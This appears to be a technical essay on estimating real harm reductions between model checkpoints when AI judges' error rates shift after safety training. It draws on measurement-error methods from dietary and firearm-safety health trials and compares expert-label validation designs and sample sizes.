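The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark (Maple and colleagues, October 2026) divides each system's uncorrected flag rate by that of a fixed reference system and turns the result into a grade. Maple and colleagues argue that this offsets part of the error common to all systems, because the same judges score them in the same way.

The common error is large. On 859 human-labelled answers, the benchmark's group of AI judges missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned the judges to miss few harmful answers, which tends to increase false positives. One person labelled most of the answers alone, so the error rates are uncertain.

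These error rates clearly do not apply to the benchmark's own results. The judges flagged 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks, but both figures would be at least 37.9% if the judges had flagged that share of harmless answers. With these error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives impossible harm rates of −59% and −42%. The labelled answers came from 15 requests and a different mix of attacks and systems, and were probably harder to judge. The problem is easier to miss when the result is plausible, as in the 1,000-prompt example, where the reused rates gave a harm rate of 3%.

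A fixed reference removes only some shared errors. If the judges miss the same share of harm in every system and never flag harmless answers, dividing one flag rate by another gives the correct ratio of harm rates. Division does not cancel false positives, even if their rate is the same for every system. With the error rates from the 859 answers, a system with a harm rate of 10% would have a flag rate of 42.5%, and a reference with a harm rate of 20% would have a flag rate of 47.0%. The system gives half as many harmful answers as the reference, but the ratio of their flag rates would be 0.90. Subtracting the flag rates would remove the shared false positives, but the difference would be 4.5 percentage points instead of the correct 10.

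Maple and colleagues acknowledge that relative grading doesn't remove errors that vary with the length and format of answers. When the same frozen judge scores two checkpoints, a fixed reference doesn't change the measured reduction. Dividing both 26% and 12.4% by the reference's flag rate still gives a drop of 52%, whatever that rate is.

A fixed set of reference answers is useful when the judge or its instructions have changed between two measurements. The developer can store answers from an older model and score them again each time. Since the answers never change, any change in their flag rate must come from the scoring. But if the stored answers don't include the new checkpoint's style, their flag rate can stay stable while the judge misses more of the new checkpoint's harm.

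## Health trials in which treatment changes how outcomes are reported

Health trials that rely on what participants report have a similar problem. People coached to eat less salt may eat less of it, or they may only say that they do. Statisticians have developed ways to handle a treatment that changes both an outcome and the error in measuring it, and much of this work applies to AI judges.

### Reported and actual sodium in the PREMIER trial

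*Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart, 2020) uses data from PREMIER, a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 810 adults with above-optimal blood pressure to lifestyle counselling or advice only. Participants told interviewers what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers estimated their sodium intake from these reports. The researchers also collected 24-hour urine samples, which measure sodium more objectively. Few trials do this, because it is expensive and a burden on participants.

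Call the difference between a person's reported and true intake the reporting error. Let μ₁ be its average in the treated group and μ₀ its average in the control group. The average report in each group is the average true intake plus the average error, so subtracting one group from the other gives

reported difference = true difference + (μ₁ − μ₀)

Random assignment makes the difference between the groups' true mean outcomes an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. The bias in the reported effect is therefore μ₁ − μ₀, the mean reporting error under treatment minus the mean reporting error under control. If both groups underreport their salt intake by the same amount on average, the errors cancel.

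In PREMIER they did not cancel at six months. The table gives average sodium on a logarithmic scale.

| | Advice only | Counselled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, reported | 7.85 | 7.64 | −0.21 |
| 6 months, urine | 8.07 | 7.97 | −0.10 |
| 6 months, reporting error | −0.22 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| 18 months, reported | 7.84 | 7.69 | −0.15 |
| 18 months, urine | 8.14 | 8.02 | −0.12 |
| 18 months, reporting error | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.03 |

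At six months, counselled participants ate 19% less sodium than the others according to their own reports, but only 10% less according to urine samples. At 18 months, the difference in reporting error was small enough to be due to chance.

With yes-or-no labels, the mean error is the flag rate minus the harm rate, so the bias in the 1,000-prompt example is the 8.6-point gap between the measured and true drops. The mean errors before and after training can still differ when the judge's error rates stay the same, because the measured difference is only J times the true difference.

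*Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable* (Keogh, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) includes a model that is a closer match for AI judges. In this model, the average reported intake is α₀ + α₁ × true intake, with separate values of α₀ and α₁ for each group. The flag-rate formula has the same linear form, with the false positive rate as α₀ and J as α₁.

### The error that an outside study cannot measure

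Most trials have no urine samples, so statisticians look to other studies for information about reporting error. One such study, OPEN, collected both self-reports and urine from 484 people. Nobody in OPEN received counselling, so statisticians can use it to estimate μ₀ but not μ₁. Ackerman and colleagues point out that if OPEN's researchers had also counselled and measured some participants, OPEN would itself have been an intervention trial.

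Even the estimate of μ₀ assumes that untreated people in the trial misreport in the same way as people in OPEN, which Ackerman and colleagues call transportability. This assumption fails if a characteristic that affects reporting is more common in one study than the other. For example, 34% of PREMIER's participants were Black, compared with 6% of OPEN's, and reporting error differed by race. The researchers therefore give more weight to the OPEN participants who most resemble PREMIER's. At 18 months, this weighting removed about 80% of the error in the estimate of μ₀. At six months, the unweighted estimate was almost exact, and weighting made it worse by about 0.10.

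Weighting does not help estimate μ₁, so Ackerman and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis from earlier work, which calculates the treatment effect under a range of plausible values for μ₁. In PREMIER at six months, the reported difference was −0.21, so the true effect would be zero if counselled participants under-reported by 0.21 more than the control group did. That would be about twice the control group's error.

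The earlier paper, *Measurement error correction and sensitivity analysis in longitudinal dietary intervention studies* (Siddique, Daniels and colleagues, 2019), used OPEN to predict each PREMIER participant's true intake from the self-report. It then shifted these predictions up or down, separately for each group, by as much as half the typical prediction error. Without any shift, the effect was −0.11 standard deviations, compared with −0.49 from the raw self-reports. Across the shifts tried, the result ranged from strongly favouring counselling to strongly favouring the control group.

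The unshifted estimate was probably too small. The urine samples suggest an effect of roughly −0.2 standard deviations, if sodium varied as much in PREMIER as in OPEN. The method assumes that a given self-report implies the same true intake in both groups. That assumption is usually false when reports are noisy and the treatment works, just as a flag from an unchanged judge is less likely to be correct once harm is rarer.

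The same issue affects some of the evidence that treatment changes reporting. In *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies*, Pittman, Stuart and Siddique (2020) found that among people in another trial who reported the same sodium intake, those coached to eat less sodium had much less in their urine. The researchers interpret this difference as a change in measurement error, but a real fall in sodium intake combined with noisy reports could produce at least part of it.

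A developer with no expert labels from the new checkpoint could run a similar sensitivity analysis. In the 1,000-prompt example, the flag rate after training is 12.4%, and the harm rate depends on what the developer assumes about the judge:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Harm rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 15% |
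| 0.60 | 0.00 | 21% |

The harm rate before training was 20%, so these assumptions allow anything from an 85% reduction to no reduction. A range this wide would not help much in deciding whether to release the model.

Adding participants does not correct the bias caused by a change in reporting error, because a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Aaby and Siddique (2021), in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, simulated trials with 372 people per group in which the treatment or the passage of time changed the reporting error. Depending on the scenario, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in 0.6% to 89.8% of trials.

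The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Aaby and Siddique describe one trial in which the treated group's reports became more accurate, and another in which participants given the most intensive treatment under-reported the most, perhaps because they wanted to please the staff.

### Clinicians' records in the ASPIRE trial

A trial can do better if it collects accurate measurements from some of its own participants in both groups. Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes*. Their example is ASPIRE, a trial that compared two ways to get clinicians in 30 children's clinics to deliver a firearm safety programme. Clinicians were supposed to talk to parents about safe storage and offer them a free cable lock. Every clinic received a reminder in its electronic records,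 and half also received training and other support.

The outcome was whether a parent received the full programme. Clinicians recorded this for about 47,000 visits, but their records could be wrong. The researchers had parents' own reports for 4,621 visits, about 10%, and treated these as the truth.

| Visits with a parent's report | Reminder only | Reminder plus support |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reported receiving the programme | 27.8% | 37.2% |
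| Clinician recorded delivering it | 31.4% | 45.2% |
| Sensitivity of clinicians' records | 58% | 84% |
| False positive rate of clinicians' records | 21% | 22% |

The support seems to have improved record-keeping as well as delivery. At these visits, the difference between the two groups is 13.8 points in clinicians' records and 9.4 in parents' reports. Splitting the 13.8 points as in the checkpoint formula gives 3.4 points from real change and 10.4 from artifact. The records overstate the difference by only 4.4 points because the reminder-only clinics' records had a J of just 0.37, so most of the real change went unrecorded.

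Isenberg and colleagues estimate each group's error rates separately and use them to correct the records from all visits. The simplest form of their method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to each group with its own sensitivity and false positive rate. The full version also lets the error rates vary with characteristics such as the number of patients a clinic sees.

The corrected effect was 11.1 points (95% interval −1.3 to 23.5). The uncorrected effect, from the clinicians' records alone, was 13.1 points (95% interval 1.7 to 30.3). Only the uncorrected interval excludes zero, but the two estimates are close compared with their uncertainty, so the trial illustrates the method better than it shows that the method was needed.

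### When the validation sample is not random

The parents who responded were not a random sample, and those who had received a free lock may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 parents received the programme, and 20% of them responded, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey would have 60 responses from parents who received the programme and 70 from parents who did not, which would suggest that 46% of parents received it instead of 30%.

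The survey could still give the right sensitivity. If clinicians recorded 80% of the 300 deliveries, they would also have recorded about 80% of the 60 in the survey, as long as a parent's decision to respond did not depend on the clinician's record. This is plausible because parents did not see the record. The method therefore takes the error rates from the survey and everything else from the records of all visits.

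Isenberg and colleagues show that the treatment effect can be recovered under four assumptions:

1. Each strategy is the same wherever a clinic uses it, and one family's treatment does not affect another family's outcome.
2. The researchers assigned the strategies to clinics at random.
3. Among parents in the same group with the same true outcome and the same measured characteristics, the clinician's record is unrelated to whether the parent responded.
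4. Clinicians are not equally likely to record a delivery whether or not it happened. In other words, J is not zero.

The assumption about who responds is the most likely to fail. A busy clinic might keep worse records and get fewer survey responses, which is one reason to include clinic size in the error model. In simulations where the error rates depended on such characteristics but the model omitted them, the estimated effect was about 6 points below the true effect of about 17 points.

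An earlier method from some of the same researchers needs stronger assumptions. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether high blood pressure raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers had clinical diagnoses for 5,669 people and brain autopsies for only 837, who were older and sicker than the rest. Their method assumes that the diagnoses have the same error rates with and without high blood pressure, and that measured characteristics fully explain who had an autopsy. ASPIRE could violate both assumptions. When Isenberg and colleagues simulated a trial like ASPIRE and wrongly assumed equal error rates, the corrected effect was biased and always further from zero than the uncorrected one, as also happens when error rates are reused for AI judges.

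### Applying this to checkpoints

| Health trial | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Safety training |
| Control group | Answers from the old checkpoint |
| Self-report or clinician's record | Judge's label |
| Urine sample or parent's report | Expert label |
| Outside study of untreated people | Expert labels from an older model |
| Parents who respond to the survey | Answers that experts read |

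An expert audit of flagged answers violates ASPIRE's assumption about who responds, because the judge's label decides which answers the experts see. A sample of answers that users complained about would probably overestimate the judge's sensitivity, even though users don't see its labels, because blatant harm is likely to draw more complaints and is easier for the judge to catch.

Developers can avoid both problems because they have much more control than trial researchers. Each participant in a trial is either treated or not, so researchers need random assignment to make the groups comparable. A developer can run the same prompt through both checkpoints and compare the judge's error on the two answers. Experts can also read the new checkpoint's answers, so the developer can measure μ₁ instead of guessing it.

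The developer can also choose at random which answers the experts read, and so doesn't need a model of who responds. Health trials may need one, because people can ignore a survey or refuse an autopsy. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, every method they compared was unbiased when the validation sample was random, but ignoring non-random selection produced an error of about 30% of the true effect.

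Even with random sampling, many accurate labels may be needed, as Keogh and colleagues found with data from TONE, another trial of a low-sodium diet. They kept the urine results for a random 10% of participants and combined them with everyone's self-reports from diet interviews. When they allowed the reporting error to differ between groups, adding the self-reports changed neither the estimated treatment effect (−0.67 on their transformed scale) nor its standard error (0.138). Assuming equal errors reduced the standard error to 0.109 but moved the estimate to −0.71, further from the −0.49 that they got with urine results from everyone. In simulations where self-reports were about as reliable as a urine test, adding them improved precision about as much as collecting roughly 40% more urine samples, so a good AI judge may help more than the diet interviews did.

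Developers are worse off in other respects. Training may affect an expert's errors too, because the expert reads the same text as the judge, whereas a urine sample does not depend on how a participant describes a meal. Random errors in urine measurements also average out over many people, but errors in yes-or-no labels generally don't, because a harmful answer can only be mislabelled as harmless, and a harmless one only as harmful.

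ASPIRE's confidence interval is about 25 points wide despite 47,000 visits, partly because the researchers assigned whole clinics and had only 30. A developer who trains a model once has the equivalent of a single treated clinic, and can't use expert labels to rule out that the result came from a lucky random seed.

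## Validation designs that separate improvement from artifact

Developers control the prompts and choose which answers experts read, so they can measure the real change in harm without assuming anything about the judge's error rates.

### Paired labels from a random sample of prompts

The design has five steps:

1. Fix one definition of harm, one judge and one set of judge instructions.
2. Run the same prompts through both checkpoints and have the judge label every answer.
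3. Draw a random sample of the prompts.
4. Have experts label both answers to each sampled prompt, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them or what the judge decided.
5. Use the sample to estimate the judge's average error at each checkpoint, and remove the difference from the measured drop.

Write 1 for a harmful label and 0 for a harmless one. The judge's error on an answer is its label minus the expert's label, so a false alarm counts as +1, a miss as −1 and a correct label as 0. The estimate is

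estimated drop = measured drop − average of (error before − error after)

where the average runs over the labelled prompts. In the 1,000-prompt example, the errors are:

| Per 1,000 prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (+1) | 80 | 34 |
| Misses (−1) | 20 | 60 |
| Average error | +0.060 | −0.026 |

The average errors differ by 0.086, so the estimated drop is 0.136 − 0.086 = 0.050, which is the true one.

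As in the health trials, the measured difference is the true difference plus the difference in average error. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in average error, whatever the mix of misses and false alarms and however much training changed that mix. The developer therefore doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or assume that either stayed the same.

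*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the method to survey statisticians of the 1970s, who called it the difference estimator. It is also the basic form of prediction-powered inference, applied to pairs. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use the paired form to compare machine translation systems and prove that it is unbiased no matter how biased the automatic metric is.

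The estimate depends on the accuracy of the expert labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human errors carry over into the judge's measured error rates. The difference estimator approximates the drop that the experts would have reported if they had read every answer, so errors like those of the clinicians in the mental health example would still distort the estimate.

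### Blinding when the style gives the version away

Experts who know which answers come from the new checkpoint may expect them to be safer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a good labelling procedure, in which two annotators labelled every answer independently, without knowing which model had written it or what the judge had decided. They then settled all 332 disagreements before anyone compared their labels with the judge's. The two annotators differed systematically, which is a reason to have the same people label both checkpoints' answers.

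Removing the version names may not hide the version for long. If the new checkpoint opens with sympathy and closes with a list of helplines, an expert will probably notice after a few dozen answers. Some precautions make guessing harder:

- Show the answers one at a time in random order, with the two answers to a prompt far apart. Side by side, the milder of two harmful answers may also look harmless by contrast.
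- Mix in answers from other models, so that no style belongs to only one version.
- Remove differences in formatting, such as headings and bold type, that have no bearing on harm.
- Ask specific questions, such as whether the answer gives a quantity or a working step, before asking for a verdict.

After the experts finish labeling, the developer can also ask them to guess which checkpoint wrote each answer. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right 90% of the time, their expectations may have influenced the labels, but the guesses alone don't show that.

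Even perfect blinding would not stop a reader from reacting to style. Li found a clear case of this with an AI judge of customer-service agents. Based on a reference check of the final database state, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-6 Sol, which saw only the company's policy and the conversations, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The policy told agents not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

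Human experts can react in the same way, like the psychiatrist who marked answers down for not mentioning that they came from an AI. A developer can test for this by having experts label some of the rewritten answers from the four-way rewriting test. If the experts' labels change when only the wording changes, the definition of harm needs to state whether that wording matters.

### How many pairs the experts must label

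The number of labels needed depends on how much the labelled quantity varies from prompt to prompt. If experts label a share h of answers as harmful, the variance of their labels is h(1 − h). The variance of the judge's error is the share of answers it mislabels minus the square of its average error. This is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964 before training and 0.094 − 0.026² = 0.0933 after.

| Variance | Before training | After training | Sum |
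|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 0.1600 | 0.1275 | 0.2875 |
| Judge's error | 0.0964 | 0.0933 | 0.1897 |

If the two checkpoints' values are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum in the last column. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / drop²

For a drop of 0.05, this gives about 600 pairs with the difference estimator and about 900 with expert labels alone. Using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a third, even though the judge is quite inaccurate after training. Each pair takes two expert verdicts, so 600 pairs require 1,200.

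The calculation assumes that the judge has labelled enough prompts to make sampling noise in the flag rates negligible. If the developer cares only about the drop on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, the numbers fall to about 370 and 470, because the experts then read a large part of the set.

Assuming that the two answers are independent is pessimistic. It implies that training turns harmful answers safe on 170 of the 1,000 prompts and safe answers harmful on 120 others. Usually the same prompts produce harmful answers at both checkpoints, so the expert labels are positively correlated. The table shows how this correlation changes the number of pairs if each of the judge's verdicts depends only on whether the answer being judged is harmful. In the "tuned" column, the judge's labels have less weight, as explained below.

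| Correlation of expert labels | Harm disappears / appears, per 1,000 | Expert labels alone | Difference estimator | Tuned estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 / 120 | 900 | 600 | 490 |
| 0.3 | 127 / 77 | 630 | 570 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 84 / 34 | 360 | 550 | 270 |

Correlation helps most when only expert labels are used, because prompts whose status doesn't change add no noise to the difference. It barely helps the difference estimator, because the judge's errors on the two answers remain nearly independent. At a correlation of 0.6, using this estimator is worse than ignoring the judge. The estimator does better if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both answers to a prompt. With a correlation of 0.22 between the judge's errors, the median that Li found for web-browsing agents, the 600 pairs in the first row would fall to about 465, still more than the 360 that experts alone would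 need when their labels have a correlation of 0.6.

The last row may be the most realistic. Across Li's pairs of coding agents, the true outcomes had a correlation of 0.615.

### Giving the judge less weight

The tuned estimator avoids this loss by using the adjustable weight λ from Fiedler's study. In the table, the best λ falls from 0.66 in the first row to 0.37 in the last. Gao and colleagues show that with many judge-labelled prompts, the share of expert labels saved roughly equals the squared correlation between the experts' differences and the judge's differences. A developer can estimate this share from a small pilot before paying for the full sample.

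*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for a single rate with yes-or-no labels and a large random labelled sample, no estimator can be more precise than the tuned one without further assumptions. The untuned version is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise still unless the judge is perfect.

The paper tested this on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using a random 10% of the votes as expert labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned estimator, 35 to 44 with the untuned one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In the first row of the table above, correcting each checkpoint with its own error rates would take about 1,130 pairs, more than using the expert labels alone would.

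These results hold only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. The paper leaves to future work the case where the two sets differ in response style. Labelling a fresh random sample from each checkpoint avoids that problem.

Actual savings can be small. Li simulated audits of 80 tasks, in which both versions' results had reference labels. Average widths of the 95% intervals, in points, were:

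| | Reference labels alone | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 14.9 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| Web-browsing agents | 15.8 | 17.6 | 13.8 |

The tuned intervals reduced the number of labels needed by roughly 9% for coding agents and 24% for web-browsing agents. The untuned intervals were wider than intervals calculated without the judge. With only 20 tasks, the tuned intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time instead of 95%, so results from a very small audit can look more certain than they are.

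### Sampling by the pair of verdicts

The judge's labels can also help decide which prompts the experts read. Each prompt has a pair of verdicts, and the developer can choose a different sampling rate for each combination. In the 1,000-prompt example, with independent answers, the groups look like this:

| Judge flagged | Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
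| Both answers | 32 | 22 | 23 | −1 |
| Only the old answer | 228 | 158 | 16 | 142 |
| Only the new answer | 92 | 2 | 67 | −65 |
| Neither answer | 648 | 18 | 44 | −26 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The developer sets each group's sampling probability in advance, draws prompts at random within each group, and weights each labelled pair by one over that probability. If experts read one in four of the "neither" prompts, each of those counts four times. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even though the sample deliberately over-represents some groups.

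The "neither" group needs to be sampled even though the judge saw no harm there and most of the answers are plain refusals, because prompts end up in this group when the judge has missed harm. Without it, the net reduction would appear to be 76 per 1,000, or 7.6 points instead of 5.0. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend a minimum sampling probability so that no group goes unsampled. They show that if a group has no labels and nothing else is known about it, the data can only give bounds. In this example, leaving the group's 648 prompts unread would allow any drop between about −57 and +72 points, a range too wide to be useful.

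Choosing the rates well brings a modest gain. The most efficient rates are proportional to how much the true difference varies within each group. Here they assign about half of the labels to the large "neither" group and reduce the number of pairs needed from 490 with the tuned estimator to about 450. Ameur and colleagues found a similar gain in simulations, where uniform sampling had a variance about 8% above the ideal. Oversampling disagreements can even reduce precision. In Li's audits of 80 coding tasks, oversampling those on which the judge's two verdicts differed gave an average interval width of 15.0 points, compared with 14.2 for a simple random sample and the tuned estimator.

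In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) labelled a small sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. From each of ten jailbreak experiments, some with defences such as input filters, they took 25 answers that a majority of automated judges had labelled as successful attacks and 25 without such a majority. They labelled all 500 themselves. The HarmBench classifier agreed with them on 82.0% of the answers from undefended models and 90.0% of those from defended ones. The other three judges were also more accurate on the defended models.

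The sampling has the right structure, but the result is weak evidence of how defences affect a judge. Luo and Han included four of the ten experiments because their automated labels looked doubtful. The published percentages fit 350 undefended and 150 defended answers, so all four were probably counted as undefended, which alone would lower the judge's measured accuracy on undefended answers. Luo and Han also report only accuracy and kappa, not separate figures for misses and false alarms. Since half of each sample was flagged by design, they would have to weight flagged and unflagged answers by how common each was in the experiment to estimate the judge's error rates.

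### When harm is rare

When harm is rare, missed harm in the "neither" group becomes the main source of uncertainty. Suppose a developer tests 100,000 prompts, and training reduces the number of harmful answers from 200 (0.20%) to 150 (0.15%). The judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and its false positive rate is 1% at both checkpoints. If experts read all of the roughly 2,300 flagged answers, they would find 180 harmful answers before training and 90 after it. Harm would appear to have fallen by 50%, when it actually fell by 25%.

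Almost all of the judge's 80 misses are among the roughly 98,000 prompts on which it flagged neither answer. A random sample of 600 of these prompts has a 62% chance of containing no harmful answers. Finding none would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. At that rate, the judge would miss about 490 harmful answers at the new checkpoint, more than three times the actual total there. Estimating the 60 actual misses to within about 20 would take tens of thousands of labels.

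Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a test shows when it finds no harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce none, that result is 0.77 times as likely under a true harm rate of 0.1% as under a rate of 0.05%, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. Raising the odds of the lower rate over the higher one tenfold takes 458 prompts without a harmful answer when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but about 4,600 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The required number is roughly inversely proportional to the harm rate.

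A more sensitive second judge can help find the missed answers, but this targeted search raises the minimum possible number of harmful answers without lowering the maximum much. Suppose the second judge picks out 2,000 of the 98,000 prompts, and these contain 60 of the 80 misses. If experts read all 2,000, the developer learns that the first judge missed at least 60 harmful answers. But 600 clean labels from the other 96,000 prompts would still allow for about 480 more.

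The developer could instead test prompts that cause harm more often, such as jailbreaks. A few hundred pairs would then be enough to measure the drop, but the result would apply to jailbreaks and not to ordinary use.

### Testing against a threshold

A release decision may depend less on the size of the drop than on whether the new harm rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this. A harm limit L corresponds to a flag rate of a = f + J × L. The test declares the model acceptable only if its flag rate is below

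a − 1.645 × √[ a(1 − a)/N + L²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ]

N is the number of answers the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the expert-labelled sample. The terms under the root are the uncertainty in the flag rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. The test is stricter when there are few expert labels, which keeps the chance of approving an unacceptable model near 5%.

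Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers from the new checkpoint in the running example, and experts label 600. The model's harm rate is 15%, so it should pass a limit of 20% and fail a limit of 10%. The judge flags 12.4% of the answers. To pass the 20% limit, the flag rate has to be below 13.1%, so the model passes. To pass the 10% limit, it has to be below 9.6%, so the model fails.

If the developer had taken the 600 labels from the old checkpoint, any flag rate below 15.8% would have met the 10% limit, and the model would have wrongly passed.

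Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more powerful than a test on the expert labels alone. For the 20% limit, the square of J would have to exceed 0.73, but after training it is 0.31, so the developer would do better to use the expert labels alone. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference were also usually more powerful than theirs. The main advantage of their test is that it shows the judge's error rates explicitly. They warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and run the test, and note that their approximations may fail when harm is very rare.

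### Planted answers and second judges

A developer can also mix answers already known to be harmful or harmless into the set that the judge labels. The developer can then calculate the judge's sensitivity on the planted harmful answers, and 200 of them are enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.90 to within about 4 percentage points. This is useful when harm is rare, because nobody has to find the harmful answers first.

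The planted answers must resemble what the new checkpoint writes. In the rare-harm example, experts confirmed 90 harmful answers after training, and dividing by the true sensitivity of 0.60 gives the correct total of 150. If the planted answers came from the old checkpoint, the measured sensitivity would still be 0.90, so the estimated total would be 100 and the reduction would again look like 50%. Li makes this point about monitoring systems that rescore a fixed set of labelled answers.

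The developer could rewrite known harmful answers in the new style, but this misses harm whose content has become subtler. Planted answers are therefore best for detecting changes in the judge itself, such as an unannounced update by its provider. The developer can also give them to the experts to measure how often the experts are wrong.

Adding a second judge requires no expert labels, but two judges do not provide enough information to determine the harm rate and each judge's two error rates. Their verdicts on one checkpoint's answers yield only three independent numbers for these five unknowns: how often both judges flag an answer, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. Three judges yield seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues show that these unknowns can be solved for if every judge has a positive J and the judges' errors are independent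 among answers with the same true status.

Judges often violate that condition. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges built on language models made many of the same errors as a different type of model, perhaps because they all applied the same written criteria. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, increasing the dependence between three judges raised the average error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 points. A random expert audit of 10% of the cases kept the error below 1 point throughout.

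Extra judges are more useful as predictors within the difference estimator, where the expert labels still remove their errors. In Li's study, averaging three judges' verdicts raised the ideal saving in labels from about 8% to 13%. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to divide a fixed budget among several predictors while keeping the estimate unbiased.

### The designs compared

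The costs below are for detecting the 5-point drop in the 1,000-prompt example with 80% power where that is possible, assuming independent answers.

| Design | What it identifies | Main assumption | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired expert labels | The real drop, and the judge's error at each checkpoint | Random sample; experts equally accurate on both checkpoints | 900 pairs alone, 600 with the judge, 490 with tuning |
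| Separate error rates per checkpoint | Each harm rate, sensitivity and false positive rate | Random sample from each checkpoint; J well above zero | About 1,130 pairs |
| Shared error rates | The real drop, if the assumption holds | Training did not change the judge's error rates | One set from the old checkpoint, none from the new |
| Flagged-only labels | False alarms, and the harm that the judge caught | Same sensitivity at both checkpoints | 384 to read every flagged answer |
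| Style rewriting | The effect of style on the flag rate | Rewriting leaves each answer as harmful as before | Perhaps 100 or more, to check the rewriting |
| Planted answers | The judge's error rates on those answers | They resemble the checkpoint's real answers | A few hundred, reusable |
| A second judge | Answers on which the judges disagree | The judges' errors are independent | None |

Only the first two designs recover the real drop when the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate both change. The others take less work and can show why the judge's accuracy changed, which the paired labels alone do not. A developer who finds a large artifact might use style rewriting to learn whether wording caused it, then fix the judge's instructions and score both checkpoints again.

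Measuring the judge's error rates separately for many kinds of answers takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose results fell into 48 categories by length, type of task and use of tools. A correction based on 600 labels had an average error of 18.8 points, and even 4,800 labels left an error of 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of each agent's own results instead kept the error at about 2 points.

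### Many checkpoints

A training run may produce dozens of checkpoints, and few developers can afford 1,200 expert verdicts on each. A first way to save money is to reuse the baseline verdicts. The old checkpoint's answers don't change, so if every comparison uses the same 600 prompts and the same definition of harm, each new checkpoint needs only 600 new verdicts. But the baseline's sampling error then affects every comparison.

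Between major comparisons, smaller random samples can help detect a change in the judge. In the running example, the judge's average error shifts by 8.6 points. If the baseline has 600 labels, a sample of 200 labels from the new checkpoint would detect this shift 93% of the time, and a sample of 50 would detect it slightly less than half the time.

Developers should not correct a later checkpoint's score with error rates measured on an earlier one just because a small sample showed no change in those rates. When Li corrected each new coding agent's score with error rates measured on its predecessor, 59 of 60 comparisons became less accurate, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

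A full new set of labels is worth the cost in these cases:

- Training introduces a new kind of answer, such as safe-completions, or new refusal wording.
- The length of answers, the share of refusals or the share of garbled text changes noticeably. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of web agents' runs but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest.
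- The judge becomes part of the training reward, or helps to filter the training data.
- The results on planted answers change, or two judges that used to agree begin to diverge.
- The developer is about to release the model or publish a reduction in harm.

If the definition of harm changes, experts must relabel the old answers as well as the new ones. If only the judge or its instructions change, the expert labels remain valid, so the developer can simply run the new judge on all the stored answers.

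Testing many checkpoints also increases the risk of a false claim. If ten checkpoints are no better than the baseline and each comparison has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 40% when the comparisons are independent. Lowering the error rate to 0.5% per comparison solves this, but detecting a 5-point drop then takes about 1,000 pairs instead of about 600. It takes fewer pairs to pick one candidate using judge labels and small samples, then measure the drop once on prompts not used to choose it.

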